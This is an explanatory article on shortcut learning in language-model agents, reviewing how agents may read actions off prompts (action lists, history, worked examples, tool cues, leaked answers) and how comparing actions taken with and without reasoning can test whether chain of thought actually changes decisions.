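# Shortcut learning in language-model agents: telling actions read off the prompt from actions changed by reasoning

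## What an agent sees before it acts, and what counts as a shortcut

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task by acting in an environment, such as a simulated kitchen, a web shop, or a collection of software functions. At each step, the model reads a text describing the task and the current state of the environment, usually writes out its reasoning, and then names an action. A program executes the action and returns a description of the result, which becomes part of the text for the next step.

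Training on tasks like these raises success rates, often by a lot, but it is harder to say why. The model may have become better at reasoning its way to a good action. It may also have learned to read the right action directly off the prompt, which is called shortcut learning. In that case, the written reasoning adds little, and the gain may vanish when the prompt looks different. Most of the direct evidence on shortcut learning in agents comes from open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters acting in text environments. These models are small by 2026 standards, and the largest commercial systems may well behave differently.

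### One step in a simulated kitchen

ALFWorld is the environment that comes up most often. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built it by making a text game to match each household task in a 3D simulator. The six types of task are putting an object somewhere, looking at an object under a lamp, cleaning, heating or cooling an object and then putting it somewhere (three types), and finding two objects of the same kind and putting both away. The player types short commands such as "open fridge 1", and the game replies with a sentence from a template. If a command fails, whatever the reason, the reply is "Nothing happens."

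Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, print the text that their models read at every step of this game. It gives the goal, the number of steps so far, the most recent observations with the action that followed each, the current observation, and a list of "admissible actions", meaning the commands that are valid at that moment. An instruction comes last: reason step by step between a pair of thinking tags, then choose one admissible action and put it between a pair of action tags. (The instruction also mentions a "guideline" that the printed template does not contain. It is probably a leftover from *Gradient Coupling* (2025), an earlier paper by the same first author, where the ALFWorld prompt had a slot for suggestions.)

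*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) uses almost the same template and prints a whole episode in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained with reinforcement learning, has to heat an egg and put it on a countertop. The agent looks in the fridge, finds no egg, tries one countertop and then the other, picks up egg 1, goes to the microwave and opens it. The paper sets the history to two steps, so at step 8 the prompt includes the lines about picking up the egg and arriving at a closed microwave, along with the current observation that the microwave is open and empty. The list of admissible actions includes "heat egg 1 with microwave 1".

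The model then writes its reasoning. It correctly describes the microwave as open and empty, but it places the egg on countertop 2, when the agent has been carrying it for two steps. It then writes that the heating command "is available" and is the appropriate next action. The agent heats the egg, the game confirms it, and the task is complete two steps later. One episode can't establish how the model chose the action, but a correct action after a mistake about the egg's location raises the question of whether the reasoning influenced the choice.

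The *prompt* is everything the model reads before it responds at a step: the task, rules, past actions and observations, current observation, and the action list if there is one. The *reasoning trace*, also called chain of thought or CoT, is the text the model writes between the prompt and the action. A *CoT action* is an action that comes after a trace. A *prompt action* is the action the model gives when it has to answer without one. Liu and colleagues get prompt actions by starting the model's response for it with the opening action tag, which leaves no room for reasoning. An ALFWorld prompt in *Act First, Reason Later* (2026) serves a similar purpose more simply, by dropping the instruction to reason and asking only for the action.

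The action list is optional. *Multi²* (2026) describes the admissible commands as something the environment "can also provide". Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, ran ALFWorld without a list at each step, whereas Liu and colleagues include one every time. Two papers can therefore both report a success rate on ALFWorld even though their agents were given quite different text.

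### The other environments, the training and the tests

ScienceWorld is a text world with tasks from the elementary-school science curriculum. Liu and colleagues' prompt for it explains the kinds of action and then lists the ones currently available. BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, tests whether a model can call functions to use software tools. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent gets a request, such as one for a heather-grey tuxedo shirt in size 3T for under 50 dollars, and has to find and buy the item using search and click commands. BabyAI is a grid world where the agent has to complete tasks such as going to the yellow ball, using sentences describing how many steps ahead or to the left each object is. Of the five environments in Xi and colleagues' setup, only BabyAI prints the valid actions at each step.

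The first of two relevant training methods is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to reproduce recorded trajectories (complete runs through a task) one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4, a much stronger model from OpenAI, play the tasks, then trained the model on the successful runs for five passes. Standard supervised fine-tuning treats errors on the trace and errors on the action the same way.

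In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts and a reward scores each one. Both groups use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. If *G* attempts earn rewards R₁ to R_G, attempt *i* gets the "advantage"

A_i = (R_i − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

and training makes the outputs with positive advantages more probable and those with negative ones less so. Say the model tries a task eight times (the group size in both papers), succeeds twice, and earns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight succeed, every difference from the mean is zero and the group has nothing to teach. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from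 a reference model, for the sake of stability.

Neither fine-tuning nor training with a reward for finishing the task usually checks how the model got from prompt to action. Fine-tuning gives the same credit for an action that matches the training example whether the model worked it out from its reasoning trace or recognised it from the prompt. Rewarding task completion makes both the traces and the actions of a successful run more probable, even if the traces had no effect on the actions.

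An *in-domain* test uses tasks like those in training, and an *out-of-domain* test uses tasks that the developers kept out of training, but papers draw the line between them in different places. Shridhar and colleagues put 140 of their test tasks in rooms that also occur in training and 134 in new rooms, and use the new rooms as the test outside the training distribution. Liu and colleagues hold back whole types of task. In ALFWorld they hold back cooling an object and finding two of a kind, in ScienceWorld the last task type of each topic, and in BFCL the setting with long contexts. Xi and colleagues go furthest, training an agent in one environment and testing it in the four others. An agent that manages a new room may still fail in a new environment, so the strength of the claim that an agent "generalises out of domain" depends on how far the test tasks differ from those in training.

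### Two things called a shortcut

The idea of a shortcut is older than language-model agents. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fail on data from a different one. In its toy example, a small network learns to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but does no better than guessing when the shapes are elsewhere, because it learned to classify them by position rather than shape.

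The example is useful because many rules fit the original pictures. A rule could use shape, location, or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller). Tests with the same arrangement can't distinguish these rules, so a test has to break the link between location and category. Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the intended rule, either. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though people usually have firm expectations about it.

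In work on agents, the meaning of "shortcut" has drifted. Liu and colleagues use it for the direct path from prompt to action, whatever that path relies on. They suspect that this path hurts generalisation, but they treat that as a hypothesis to test, not as part of the definition. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) defines an "interface shortcut" more strictly, as a habit of exploiting particular action names or patterns of use that were frequent in training. An agent with that habit should do worse when someone renames the actions. This definition applies Geirhos and colleagues' sense of "shortcut" to agents. Xi and colleagues suggest something similar, that agents in BabyAI come to depend on the printed action list and then do badly where there is none.

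We often want an agent to go straight from prompt to action, and doing so is not necessarily a shortcut. Suppose an agent is standing at an open microwave with an egg in hand and has been told to heat the egg. After thousands of similar games, it should hardly need to reason about what to do next. If it still chooses the right action in an unfamiliar kitchen, with different command names and no list of commands, the lack of reasoning is not a problem.

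Compare that with a cruder rule: pick the listed command that has the most words in common with the goal. At step 8 of the egg task this rule gives the same action, and no score could reveal the difference. Take away the list, or rename the commands, and the rule collapses. (The rule is an invention for illustration. Nobody has shown that the model in that episode follows it.)

A *direct route* is any computation, sound or not, that takes the model from prompt to action without depending on the written reasoning. A *prompt shortcut* is a direct route that relies on features of the prompt which predict the action in training but stop predicting it when conditions change. Only the prompt shortcut is a fault, and even then it depends on what conditions the agent will meet. Relying on an action list does no harm if the developer can guarantee an accurate list at every step for as long as the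 agent is in use, but it becomes a problem if the agent is expected to work without one.

An example comes from the development of ALFWorld. Shridhar and colleagues first trained their agent, a much smaller network than today's language models, to choose from candidate commands supplied by the game engine. They report that it quickly overfitted without learning what objects are for or what must be true before an action can work. It had no success when they moved it to the 3D simulator, where the engine isn't available to supply candidates. They then switched to an agent that writes its commands word by word. They mention this in only a few lines of an appendix and describe no controlled comparison, so the candidate list is a likely but unproven cause.

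### Equal scores, different agents

Suppose two agents each choose the right action in 80 of 100 test situations after reasoning. If they had to answer immediately, agent A would get 50 right and agent B would get 79. Reasoning corrects 34 of A's wrong choices and makes 4 of its right ones wrong, while it corrects only one of B's. The agents have the same success rate but differ in their *CoT-minus-prompt gap*, the accuracy of CoT actions minus that of prompt actions, which is 30 points for A and 1 point for B.

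Improvement from training is ambiguous in the same way. A score could rise from 60 to 80 because reasoning corrects more mistakes or because the first guesses contain fewer of them. Liu and colleagues make this point, and in their experiments the prompt actions improved along with the CoT actions while the gap between them stayed roughly flat. This isn't necessarily a problem. Agent B's good first guesses may rest on knowledge that applies in any setting, and agent A's reasoning may fail on an unfamiliar task. But anyone relying on an agent to reason through problems in a new setting has some reason to trust A and, so far, none to trust B.

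Given a prompt *p*, the model first produces a reasoning trace *z*, and then an action *a* given both *p* and *z*. The main difficulty in getting reasoning to correct an action is that the model still has the whole prompt in view as it writes the action, so *a* can depend on *p* through *z*, directly, or both.

*Revision by reasoning* is a change from the prompt action to a different action, caused by the trace. For such changes to respond to the situation, the trace must depend on the situation and the action must depend on the trace. Either dependence can fail without the other. A model might write the same stock paragraph about searching the likely places in every kitchen it enters. Even if its action followed that paragraph faithfully, the reasoning would carry no information about this particular kitchen, so it could correct a mistake only by luck. Or the model might describe the kitchen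 accurately and in detail when the prompt has in effect already settled the action, so that a different trace would lead to the same command.

The two links need different experiments. To check whether the trace depends on the situation, an evaluator changes something in the prompt that ought to matter, such as where the egg is, and checks whether the trace changes to match. To check whether the action depends on the trace, the evaluator keeps the prompt fixed and changes the trace. Even when both links hold, reasoning may not change the action, because a careful trace can lead to the same action the model would have taken without it. A revision can also make the action worse.

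In the egg episode, the link from situation to trace is only partial. The model lost track of the egg but correctly picked the heating command from the list. The episode doesn't show whether there is a link from trace to action. The agent took the action recommended in its trace, but a model with no trace might have picked the same command from the same list. Testing this would require rerunning step 8, once with no trace and once with a trace that recommends going back to countertop 2.

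## Find the parts of the prompt that could give the action away

Before rerunning a step with a different trace, it helps to check which parts of the prompt could determine the action without any reasoning. In ALFWorld, the main candidates are the goal, the history and the action list. Other agents' prompts also include worked examples, tool descriptions and formatting instructions.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the length of such prompts is a large part of the problem. In the agent environments, the prompt action and the CoT action agreed more and more often as training went on. This did not happen during training on three sets of exam-style questions with short prompts: MATH (competition mathematics), MedQA (medicine) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The result fits their explanation, but exam questions also lack the earlier steps and environment responses that an agent's prompt includes.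 What the extra text contains may matter more than how long it is, so an evaluator has to go through the prompt part by part.

Each part in the table has a crude rule for predicting the action, and most of the rules take almost no compute to run on recorded steps.

| Part of the prompt | How it can predict the action | Cheap baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Past actions and observations | Actions tend to follow routines | Repeat the last action, or guess from the last few actions alone |
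| Worked examples | The solution has the same steps with other names | Copy the example's next action and swap the names |
| Tags, headers and formatting | In training they mostly came with one tool | Choose the tool from the tag alone |
| Task description | It names the action or contains the answer | Answer from the task description alone |
| Action list | Few valid commands fit the goal | Pick the listed action that shares most words with the goal |
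| Everything except the current observation | Together, the other parts may be enough | Answer with the observation removed |

If one of these rules scores high, the agent may be following it, but the score doesn't prove that it is. The steps where the rule is wrong are more useful to look at. Suppose a rule gets 80 of 100 steps right and the agent gets 85. Two very different agents could get that score: one that is right on 17 of the 20 steps where the rule fails, and one that is right on only 5 of them.

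### History and the copycat problem

Researchers who train cars and robots by imitation ran into this problem well before language-model agents existed. In imitation learning, a model learns to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first is given images of the view through the windshield and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, while the second is given the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the recorded driving well, but the first drives badly on the road because it has learned to brake only when the brake light is already on.

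Past actions can have the same effect as the brake light. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem and illustrate it with a car at a red light. The expert brakes in every frame until the light turns green and accelerates in every frame after that. In a recording of 100 frames, a model that always repeats the expert's previous action would be right in 98 of the 99 frames after the first, and wrong only when the light changes. But when the same model drives the car, it repeats its own previous action. It starts by braking, so it keeps braking and the car never moves.

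Seeing more history can lower a model's performance in use because the model can learn to copy past actions. During training, the history contains the expert's actions, and the expert's previous action is nearly always a good guide to the next one. In use, the history contains the model's own actions, so copying them repeats its mistakes. A model that sees only the current frame can't copy past actions and has to base its action on the traffic light.

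Testing on recordings that the model hasn't seen doesn't reveal the problem, because those histories also contain the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier study of driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Adding the car's past positions improved prediction on held-out recordings (a perplexity of 0.834 instead of 0.989, where lower is better). But when driving, the model with history scored only about half as well on distance (145 against 269) and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot from run to run, so the size of that difference is uncertain. De Haan and colleagues also found that printing the previous action as a small number in the corner of the screen in the Atari game Pong made the model better at predicting the expert but worse at playing.

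Wen and colleagues expect the problem when an expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the model can easily recover past actions from its input. They tested this on six simulated robots, using imitators that saw only the joint positions in the current and previous frames. For each robot, they trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine. The imitators' actions were easier to predict than the experts' for all six robots. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. Some imitators of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, never started moving. Across the six robots, the more predictable the imitator was relative to its expert, the less reward it tended to earn.

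Deleting the history can lower performance. In the same experiments, imitators with history earned more reward than imitators without it on five of the six robots, because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. On HalfCheetah, adding history raised average reward from −38 to 820, against 1,336 for the expert. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) lists Wen and colleagues among six studies where history did worse, which seems inconsistent with that result. But it also draws two useful points from their work. A model may benefit from its history and still do worse than it could, because it sometimes copies from it. A model can also infer its past actions from the observations even if they aren't listed. In ALFWorld, cutting the line with the agent's last command would achieve little if the next line still reported that the agent had opened the cabinet.

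Gentler methods can also weaken the habit. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes one group that randomly dropped information about past positions from half of the training examples, and another that penalised the model for retaining too much about past actions. Wen and colleagues tried random dropping on six robots, and it did worse than leaving the history intact on five of them. Their method trains a second network to guess the previous action from the imitator's internal features, while the imitator learns to prevent this. The second network also receives the correct next action, so the imitator has no reason to discard information that the two actions share.

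On Hopper, a version of this method had about ten times the prediction error of ordinary imitation on held-out recordings (0.0095 against 0.0009), but it got more than twice the reward (683 against 293). Choosing between the two by prediction error alone would therefore have selected the one that performed worse.

None of this evidence comes from language models, but supervised fine-tuning on recorded runs is also imitation learning, and an agent's prompt often includes its past actions in full. The baseline needs adapting, because the agent in the egg episode never gave the same command twice in a row, so repeating the last command would never have been right. But household tasks do have routines, such as taking the object, going to the appliance, opening it and using it. A better rule for ALFWorld would predict the kind of command that usually follows the previous two in the training runs.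 Reinforcement learning should reduce the copycat problem, because the history contains the model's own actions in training, as it does in use, and an agent stuck at a red light earns no reward.

### Worked examples that resemble the task

Many agents' prompts contain solved examples. ReAct, a prompting method that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022, places two before the new task, each alternating written thoughts with commands. For instance, an early thought lists where a spray bottle is likely to be, and a later one is that the agent has found it and should now take it. In ALFWorld, both examples always come from the same type of task as the new one. An agent that has to put a soap bottle on the toilet may just have read how to put a spray bottle on the toilet, so it could do much of the task by copying the example and changing a word.

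In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether ReAct's success depends on placing thoughts between actions, on what the thoughts contain, or on how closely the examples resemble the task. They changed only the prompts and did no training. The journal version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), adds the WebShop environment and more models.

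To answer the first question, they moved all the thoughts to the start of each example. In another version, they also replaced object and place names with general terms. For the second, they replaced useful thoughts with a placebo ("Take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step"), reversed the order of the sentences, or inserted failed actions with or without an explanation of the failure. For the third, they swapped object names for synonyms, changed the goal location, used only the shortest possible solutions, or took one or both examples from a different type of task. This table gives some ALFWorld success rates from the journal version, in percent.

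| Model | ReAct | No thoughts | Thoughts at the start | Placebo thoughts | One example of another type | Both of another type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 34.3 | 46.6 | 30 | 28.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 50.7 | 44 | 61.9 | 41 | 17.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 23.3 | – | 43.3 | 36.6 | 16.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 26.7 | 70.0 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 20 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 43.3 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 6.6 |

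In the last column, where both examples come from another type of task, no model succeeded more than 7% of the time, even though the tasks take place in the same world and share most of their commands. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models were retrieving and adapting the examples rather than reasoning.

The agent's failures don't seem to come only from missing commands. An agent that has to heat an egg may never have seen the heating command if both examples are about putting things away, but success also fell in two further tests with GPT-3.5 Instruct where the examples contained every kind of command the task needed. It fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put away one object and the task was to put away two. It fell from 18% to 0% when the examples showed heating an object and the task was just to put one somewhere.

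The evidence that the content of the thoughts has minimal influence is weaker than the authors make it sound. The placebo beat real thoughts in three of the five models, but Claude 3 Opus, the best of them under ReAct, dropped from 56.6% to 30% with the placebo. The effect of wording also varied between models. Using synonyms in the examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 27.6% to 1.6%, but GPT-3.5 Instruct's only from 50.7% to 47.6%.

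Some of the smaller differences may be noise. The GPT-4 and Claude runs used only 60 tasks each, but the journal version's confidence intervals have the width expected from 100 tasks for every model, so they should be about 30% wider for these runs. The two versions of the paper also report different ReAct scores for GPT-3.5 Instruct, 44.7% in Verma and colleagues and 50.7% in Bhambri and colleagues, with the same placebo score in both. The placebo therefore lowers this model's score by either 4 points or 10, depending on the version. The drop in the last column is much too large for these problems to explain.

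The WebShop results add little, since every model succeeded on at most 8% of tasks. GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld under every prompt, including the ordinary one, because it wrote justifications along with its commands and the program couldn't parse the output. That score therefore doesn't measure planning or the use of examples.

These results come from 2023 and 2024 models and shouldn't be assumed to hold for current ones without a new test. Liu and colleagues provide a partial check. In their trained agents, actions taken after reasoning kept an advantage over immediate ones, so the written reasoning had some use there. But the ALFWorld prompt they print contains no worked examples, so their work can't show whether newer models still rely so heavily on examples. The test is easy to repeat on any agent whose prompt has examples, by replacing them with examples from another type of task,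 printing the available commands so that vocabulary isn't an issue, and comparing the results.

### Cues that come with one tool

Unlike examples, which are meant to help, some parts of a prompt have no bearing on the task, such as source tags and file headers. A model may learn to act on those as well. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted such cues, so they knew exactly what the shortcut would be.

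One experiment used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter open model, as an agent that could search the web or run Python code. Half of its 1,000 training questions were factual ones from Natural Questions, where a search helps, and half were maths problems from DeepMath, where code helps. In one training run, every factual question started with a tag that looked like the reference number of a web index, and the maths problems had no tag. The agent could therefore learn to search either when a question needed facts or when it saw the tag, and both habits would work equally well in training.

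The test breaks that link by adding the tag to maths problems. For each problem, Yang and colleagues compared the rate of search calls with and without the tag:

ΔSearch = (search rate with the cue) − (search rate without it)

On DeepMath problems, the trained agent's search rate was 22.6% with the tag and 2.7% without it, a difference of 19.9 percentage points. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the rate was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it, a difference of 39.2 points. Before training, the model almost never searched on either set, with or without the tag. After training without any cue, the tag changed the search rate by less than 2 points.

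Checking only the final answers would have missed most of this. The tag lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points on DeepMath and 1.4 on GSM8K, because the agent could run a pointless search, ignore the result and still solve the problem.

Cues that suggest code, such as the header of a Python notebook, had almost no such effect. Yang and colleagues added them to the maths half of the training set and tested whether they led to unnecessary Python calls on factual questions. On Natural Questions, the notebook header lowered the rate of these calls by 0.3 points, and a plain "code" tag raised it by 0.7. The first line of a Python script raised it by 5.2 points, but it also raised it by 4.1 points after training with no cue.

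Their explanation is that a cue becomes linked only to a skill the agent has learned. During the 30 training steps, accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%. The agent got better at searching but not at using Python for maths, so it had no reliable habit for the code cues to trigger.

Another possibility is that the code cues were poor cues. To test this, the authors put code cues on the factual questions and search cues on the maths problems. The search cues led to no meaningful rise in Python calls. The code cues raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned to search well. So the cue's meaning matters too, because a tag that suggests the web is a much better trigger for searching than one that suggests programming.

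In all of these runs, however, the agent learned to search but not to use Python, so some other difference between the two tools could explain the asymmetry. A more direct test would be to train the agent until it also improves at maths and see whether the code cues start to work. Each result also comes from a single training run, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

The effect also depends on how strongly the cue correlates with factual questions in the training data. When the cue was an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, searches on DeepMath rose by 21.7 points if the cue always came with factual questions. They rose by 11.7 points at a correlation of 80% and did not rise at 70%. If this held more widely, weak correlations would be fairly harmless, but one run per setting can't establish a threshold.

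Yang and colleagues also suppressed the habit by having another model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each one it judged unnecessary. The search rate on maths problems then fell to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue. They report this only for maths problems, where searching is never useful, so we don't yet know whether such an agent still searches when it should.

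Nobody plants the cues in an ordinary training set, so the evaluator has to find them. An easy way is to count how often each tool follows each tag, header or stock phrase in the training prompts. If a phrase almost always comes with one tool, the evaluator can test it by adding it to tasks that don't need the tool and removing it from tasks that do. Tool names can also act as cues, but they need a different test because the agent must have some name for each tool.

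### Answers in the task description

Sometimes the task description contains the whole answer. In SWE-bench, an agent reads a report of a real software issue from GitHub and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan et al., 2024) examined the passing solutions from one agent, SWE-Agent with GPT-4. In 32.67% of them, the issue report or its comments already contained the fix. In such cases, an agent may need to do little more than find the suggested code and put it in the right file.

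A simple baseline is to give the model the issue report without the code and ask for the fix. If it succeeds, the report alone was enough. Real bug reports often suggest a fix, and an agent that uses a good suggestion is doing its job, so the score is misleading only if people take it as evidence that the agent can diagnose problems on its own.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set of the benchmark's problems that human reviewers had screened, and said the set was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. According to a report in The Decoder and Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified (September 2026), which rates it "Flawed", the audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it covered had tests that rejected correct solutions. Searching the prompt for leaked answers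 would not detect the faulty tests or the solutions a model remembers from training.

ALFWorld's descriptions also give away actions, but to a lesser degree. A goal such as heating an egg and putting it on a countertop contains most of the words in the two key commands, so matching words between the goal and the action list is a sensible baseline.

### What an action list rules out

In the egg task, an agent that matches words would first choose a command to go to a countertop, since "countertop" is in the goal, and would come across the egg by moving between countertops. It would then pick the egg up, because that command contains both "egg" and "countertop". At the next step, the best match would be to put the egg back on the countertop, so the agent would keep picking it up and putting it down. The rule gets several steps right but never completes the task. Like the copycat policy, it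 needs testing both on single recorded steps and in control of a whole episode.

Because the list contains only valid commands, it also reveals information about the state of the kitchen. For example, the command to heat the egg is valid only if the agent has the egg and is at the microwave. That may be why the model in the episode chose the right command after losing track of the egg. If the baseline that removes the current observation keeps the list, much of the observation stays in the prompt in another form, so the evaluator should remove both or replace the list with something less revealing.

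One replacement for a list of commands is a short set of templates, such as "heat [object] with [object]", which the agent fills in itself. *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared lists and templates in 16 models, with 100 tasks per environment and up to 30 steps per task. The templates were much shorter than the lists, with 11 replacing 30 to 40 commands in ALFWorld and 26 replacing 400 to 600 in ScienceWorld.

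A list gives the agent a multiple-choice question at each step, while templates require it to work out which objects are within reach, what they are called and which of them a template accepts. All 16 models did worse with templates in ALFWorld, by an average of 33.4 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 87% to 27%, and GPT-4.1 from 61% to 16%.

In ScienceWorld the advantage was reversed. Thirteen of the 16 models did better with templates, and the average score was 8.1 points higher. (GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B have identical pairs of ScienceWorld scores in the results, which looks like a copying error. Without those two models, the average advantage is 6.5 points.) Xu and colleagues explain that a list of commands saves the model the effort of filling in templates, but when the list has several hundred commands, the effort of reading it outweighs that help.

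The drop in ALFWorld may overstate how far the models relied on the list to tell them what to do. Most of them also wrote more invalid commands when they had only templates, and an agent can choose the right action but get an object's name wrong. To separate wrong choices from wrongly written commands, an evaluator could record what the agent meant to do whenever a command fails, or accept commands that are wrong only in form.

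Xu and colleagues also kept the list and padded it with commands that would fail or had nothing to do with the task, up to 1,024 in total. Success in ALFWorld fell steadily as the list grew, which they attributed to the difficulty of searching a longer list. But the padding also meant that not every command on the list was valid, and an agent that had relied on every command being valid would do worse even if it could read a list of any length. Padding with valid but useless commands would avoid this problem, though ALFWorld may not have enough of them. A simpler test keeps the list at its normal length and replaces half of the valid commands with invalid ones, always leaving in the command that the task needs. If success falls, list length can't be the reason. Xi and colleagues attribute an agent's failure in BabyAI to the list, and this test would be a useful check before drawing that conclusion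 in another environment.

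## Compare the actions taken with and without reasoning

Simple rules show how much of an agent's behaviour the prompt could explain, but the agent may not follow any of them. A more direct test is to compare what the agent does with and without reasoning. At step 8 of the egg task, the evaluator would run the model once as usual and once with the opening action tag already in place, so that it skips the reasoning. If it heats the egg both times, it probably didn't need the reasoning to choose that action.

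### How the comparison works

Liu and colleagues ran this comparison on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Testing only the finished agent would show whether reasoning helps it. Testing each checkpoint also shows whether the agent improves during training only when it reasons or also when it acts immediately.

The experiments used Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, in sizes of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Some tests also included a Llama model from Meta. The environments were ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and BFCL. Supervised fine-tuning used GPT-5.4's successful runs, split into training and validation sets. Reinforcement learning used GRPO for 200 steps.

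On the validation set, they checked how often the prompt action and the CoT action each matched the *reference action*, the one in the recorded run. They also had the agents play whole episodes of unseen tasks, once reasoning before every action and once acting immediately at every step. They then showed GPT-5.4 the prompt from a single step with both actions and asked which was better, or whether they were about equally good. In a manual check of 100 of these judgments, 93 agreed with human ones.

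Each measure makes up for a weakness in another. On recorded runs, the agent has the same advantage as the copycat imitators, since it may be at the microwave with the egg only because GPT-5.4 got it there. In a whole episode without reasoning, the agent has to find the egg and get to the microwave itself, choosing each action immediately.

Whole episodes can exaggerate small differences, though. Suppose a task takes ten steps and any wrong step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete about 60% of its tasks, and one that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete about 74%. The 2-point gap per step becomes a 14-point gap per episode. Real agents can often recover from a bad step, so the true effect is hard to predict. Asking GPT-5.4 about single steps avoids the problem.

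### Both kinds of action got better

During fine-tuning, prompt actions and CoT actions rose in parallel in how often they matched the reference action. In whole episodes, agents did better with reasoning than without it throughout training, by a roughly constant margin. GPT-5.4 also preferred the CoT action at a stable rate. Meanwhile, the two modes generally chose the same action more often as training went on, under both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

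On the out-of-domain tasks, reasoning gave only a limited improvement over the actions read off the prompt. This is a little disappointing, because we most want reasoning to make up for a bad first guess when the task is unfamiliar.

Liu and colleagues give an example of reasoning that adds little. An agent has to put a cool tomato in the microwave, and the history shows that it has already taken the tomato from the countertop. In its reasoning, the agent focuses on examining the tomato again to verify its temperature. This sounds sensible, but the resulting action is no real improvement on the prompt action.

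These results are good evidence that much of the gain from training doesn't depend on fresh reasoning at every step, because the agents were trained to reason before acting and still got better at acting without it. It is less clear what the flat gap between performance with and without reasoning implies about the reasoning itself. Liu and colleagues argue that the gap should widen if training mainly improved the model's ability to revise actions by reasoning. They add that their findings don't settle whether reasoning ability improved in an absolute sense, and some arithmetic shows why that caution is needed.

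### A flat gap can hide better reasoning

Imagine testing an agent on the same 100 decisions early and late in training. Each decision has exactly one right action and four possible results. The numbers here are invented.

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Both actions right | 35 | 68 |
| Only the CoT action right | 15 | 12 |
| Only the prompt action right | 5 | 2 |
| Both actions wrong | 45 | 18 |
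| CoT accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Prompt accuracy | 40% | 70% |
| CoT-minus-prompt gap | 10 points | 10 points |
| Wrong prompt actions that reasoning repairs | 15 of 60 (25%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Right prompt actions that reasoning spoils | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 2 of 70 (2.9%) |

The gap is 10 points both times, even though reasoning in the late agent corrects a larger share of the wrong prompt actions and makes a smaller share of the right ones wrong. The gap doesn't grow because the late agent makes half as many mistakes in its prompt actions, which leaves fewer for reasoning to correct.

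The relationship is easy to write down. If *P* is the prompt accuracy, *r* the share of wrong prompt actions that reasoning repairs, and *h* the share of right ones that it spoils, then

gap = r × (1 − P) − h × P

Early in training, this gives 0.25 × 0.60 − 0.125 × 0.40 = 0.10. If the prompt accuracy then rises to 70% while *r* and *h* stay the same, the gap becomes 0.25 × 0.30 − 0.125 × 0.70, or about −0.01, so reasoning makes the agent slightly worse. The reasoning would have to improve to keep the gap at 0.10.

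A flat gap doesn't show that reasoning has improved, either. Suppose the early results, in the order of the table, were 20, 30, 20 and 30, and the late ones were 70, 10, 0 and 20. The accuracies and the gap are the same as in the previous example, so the two accuracy curves can't distinguish the examples. But here the share of wrong prompt actions that reasoning repairs falls from 50% to 33%.

So evaluators should report all four cells at each checkpoint. This costs nothing extra, because they already have both actions for every decision. Without the cells, the flat gap in Liu and colleagues' results is compatible with reasoning that got better at revising actions, got worse, or stayed the same. (Their claim that later checkpoints revise less rests mainly on a separate test with conflicting traces.)

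A repair rate that stays at 25% could mean that reasoning has improved, because the 30 prompt actions that are still wrong late in training are probably harder cases than the 60 that were wrong early on. One way to control for this is to look only at decisions where the prompt action is wrong at both checkpoints, and count how many of them reasoning repairs at each.

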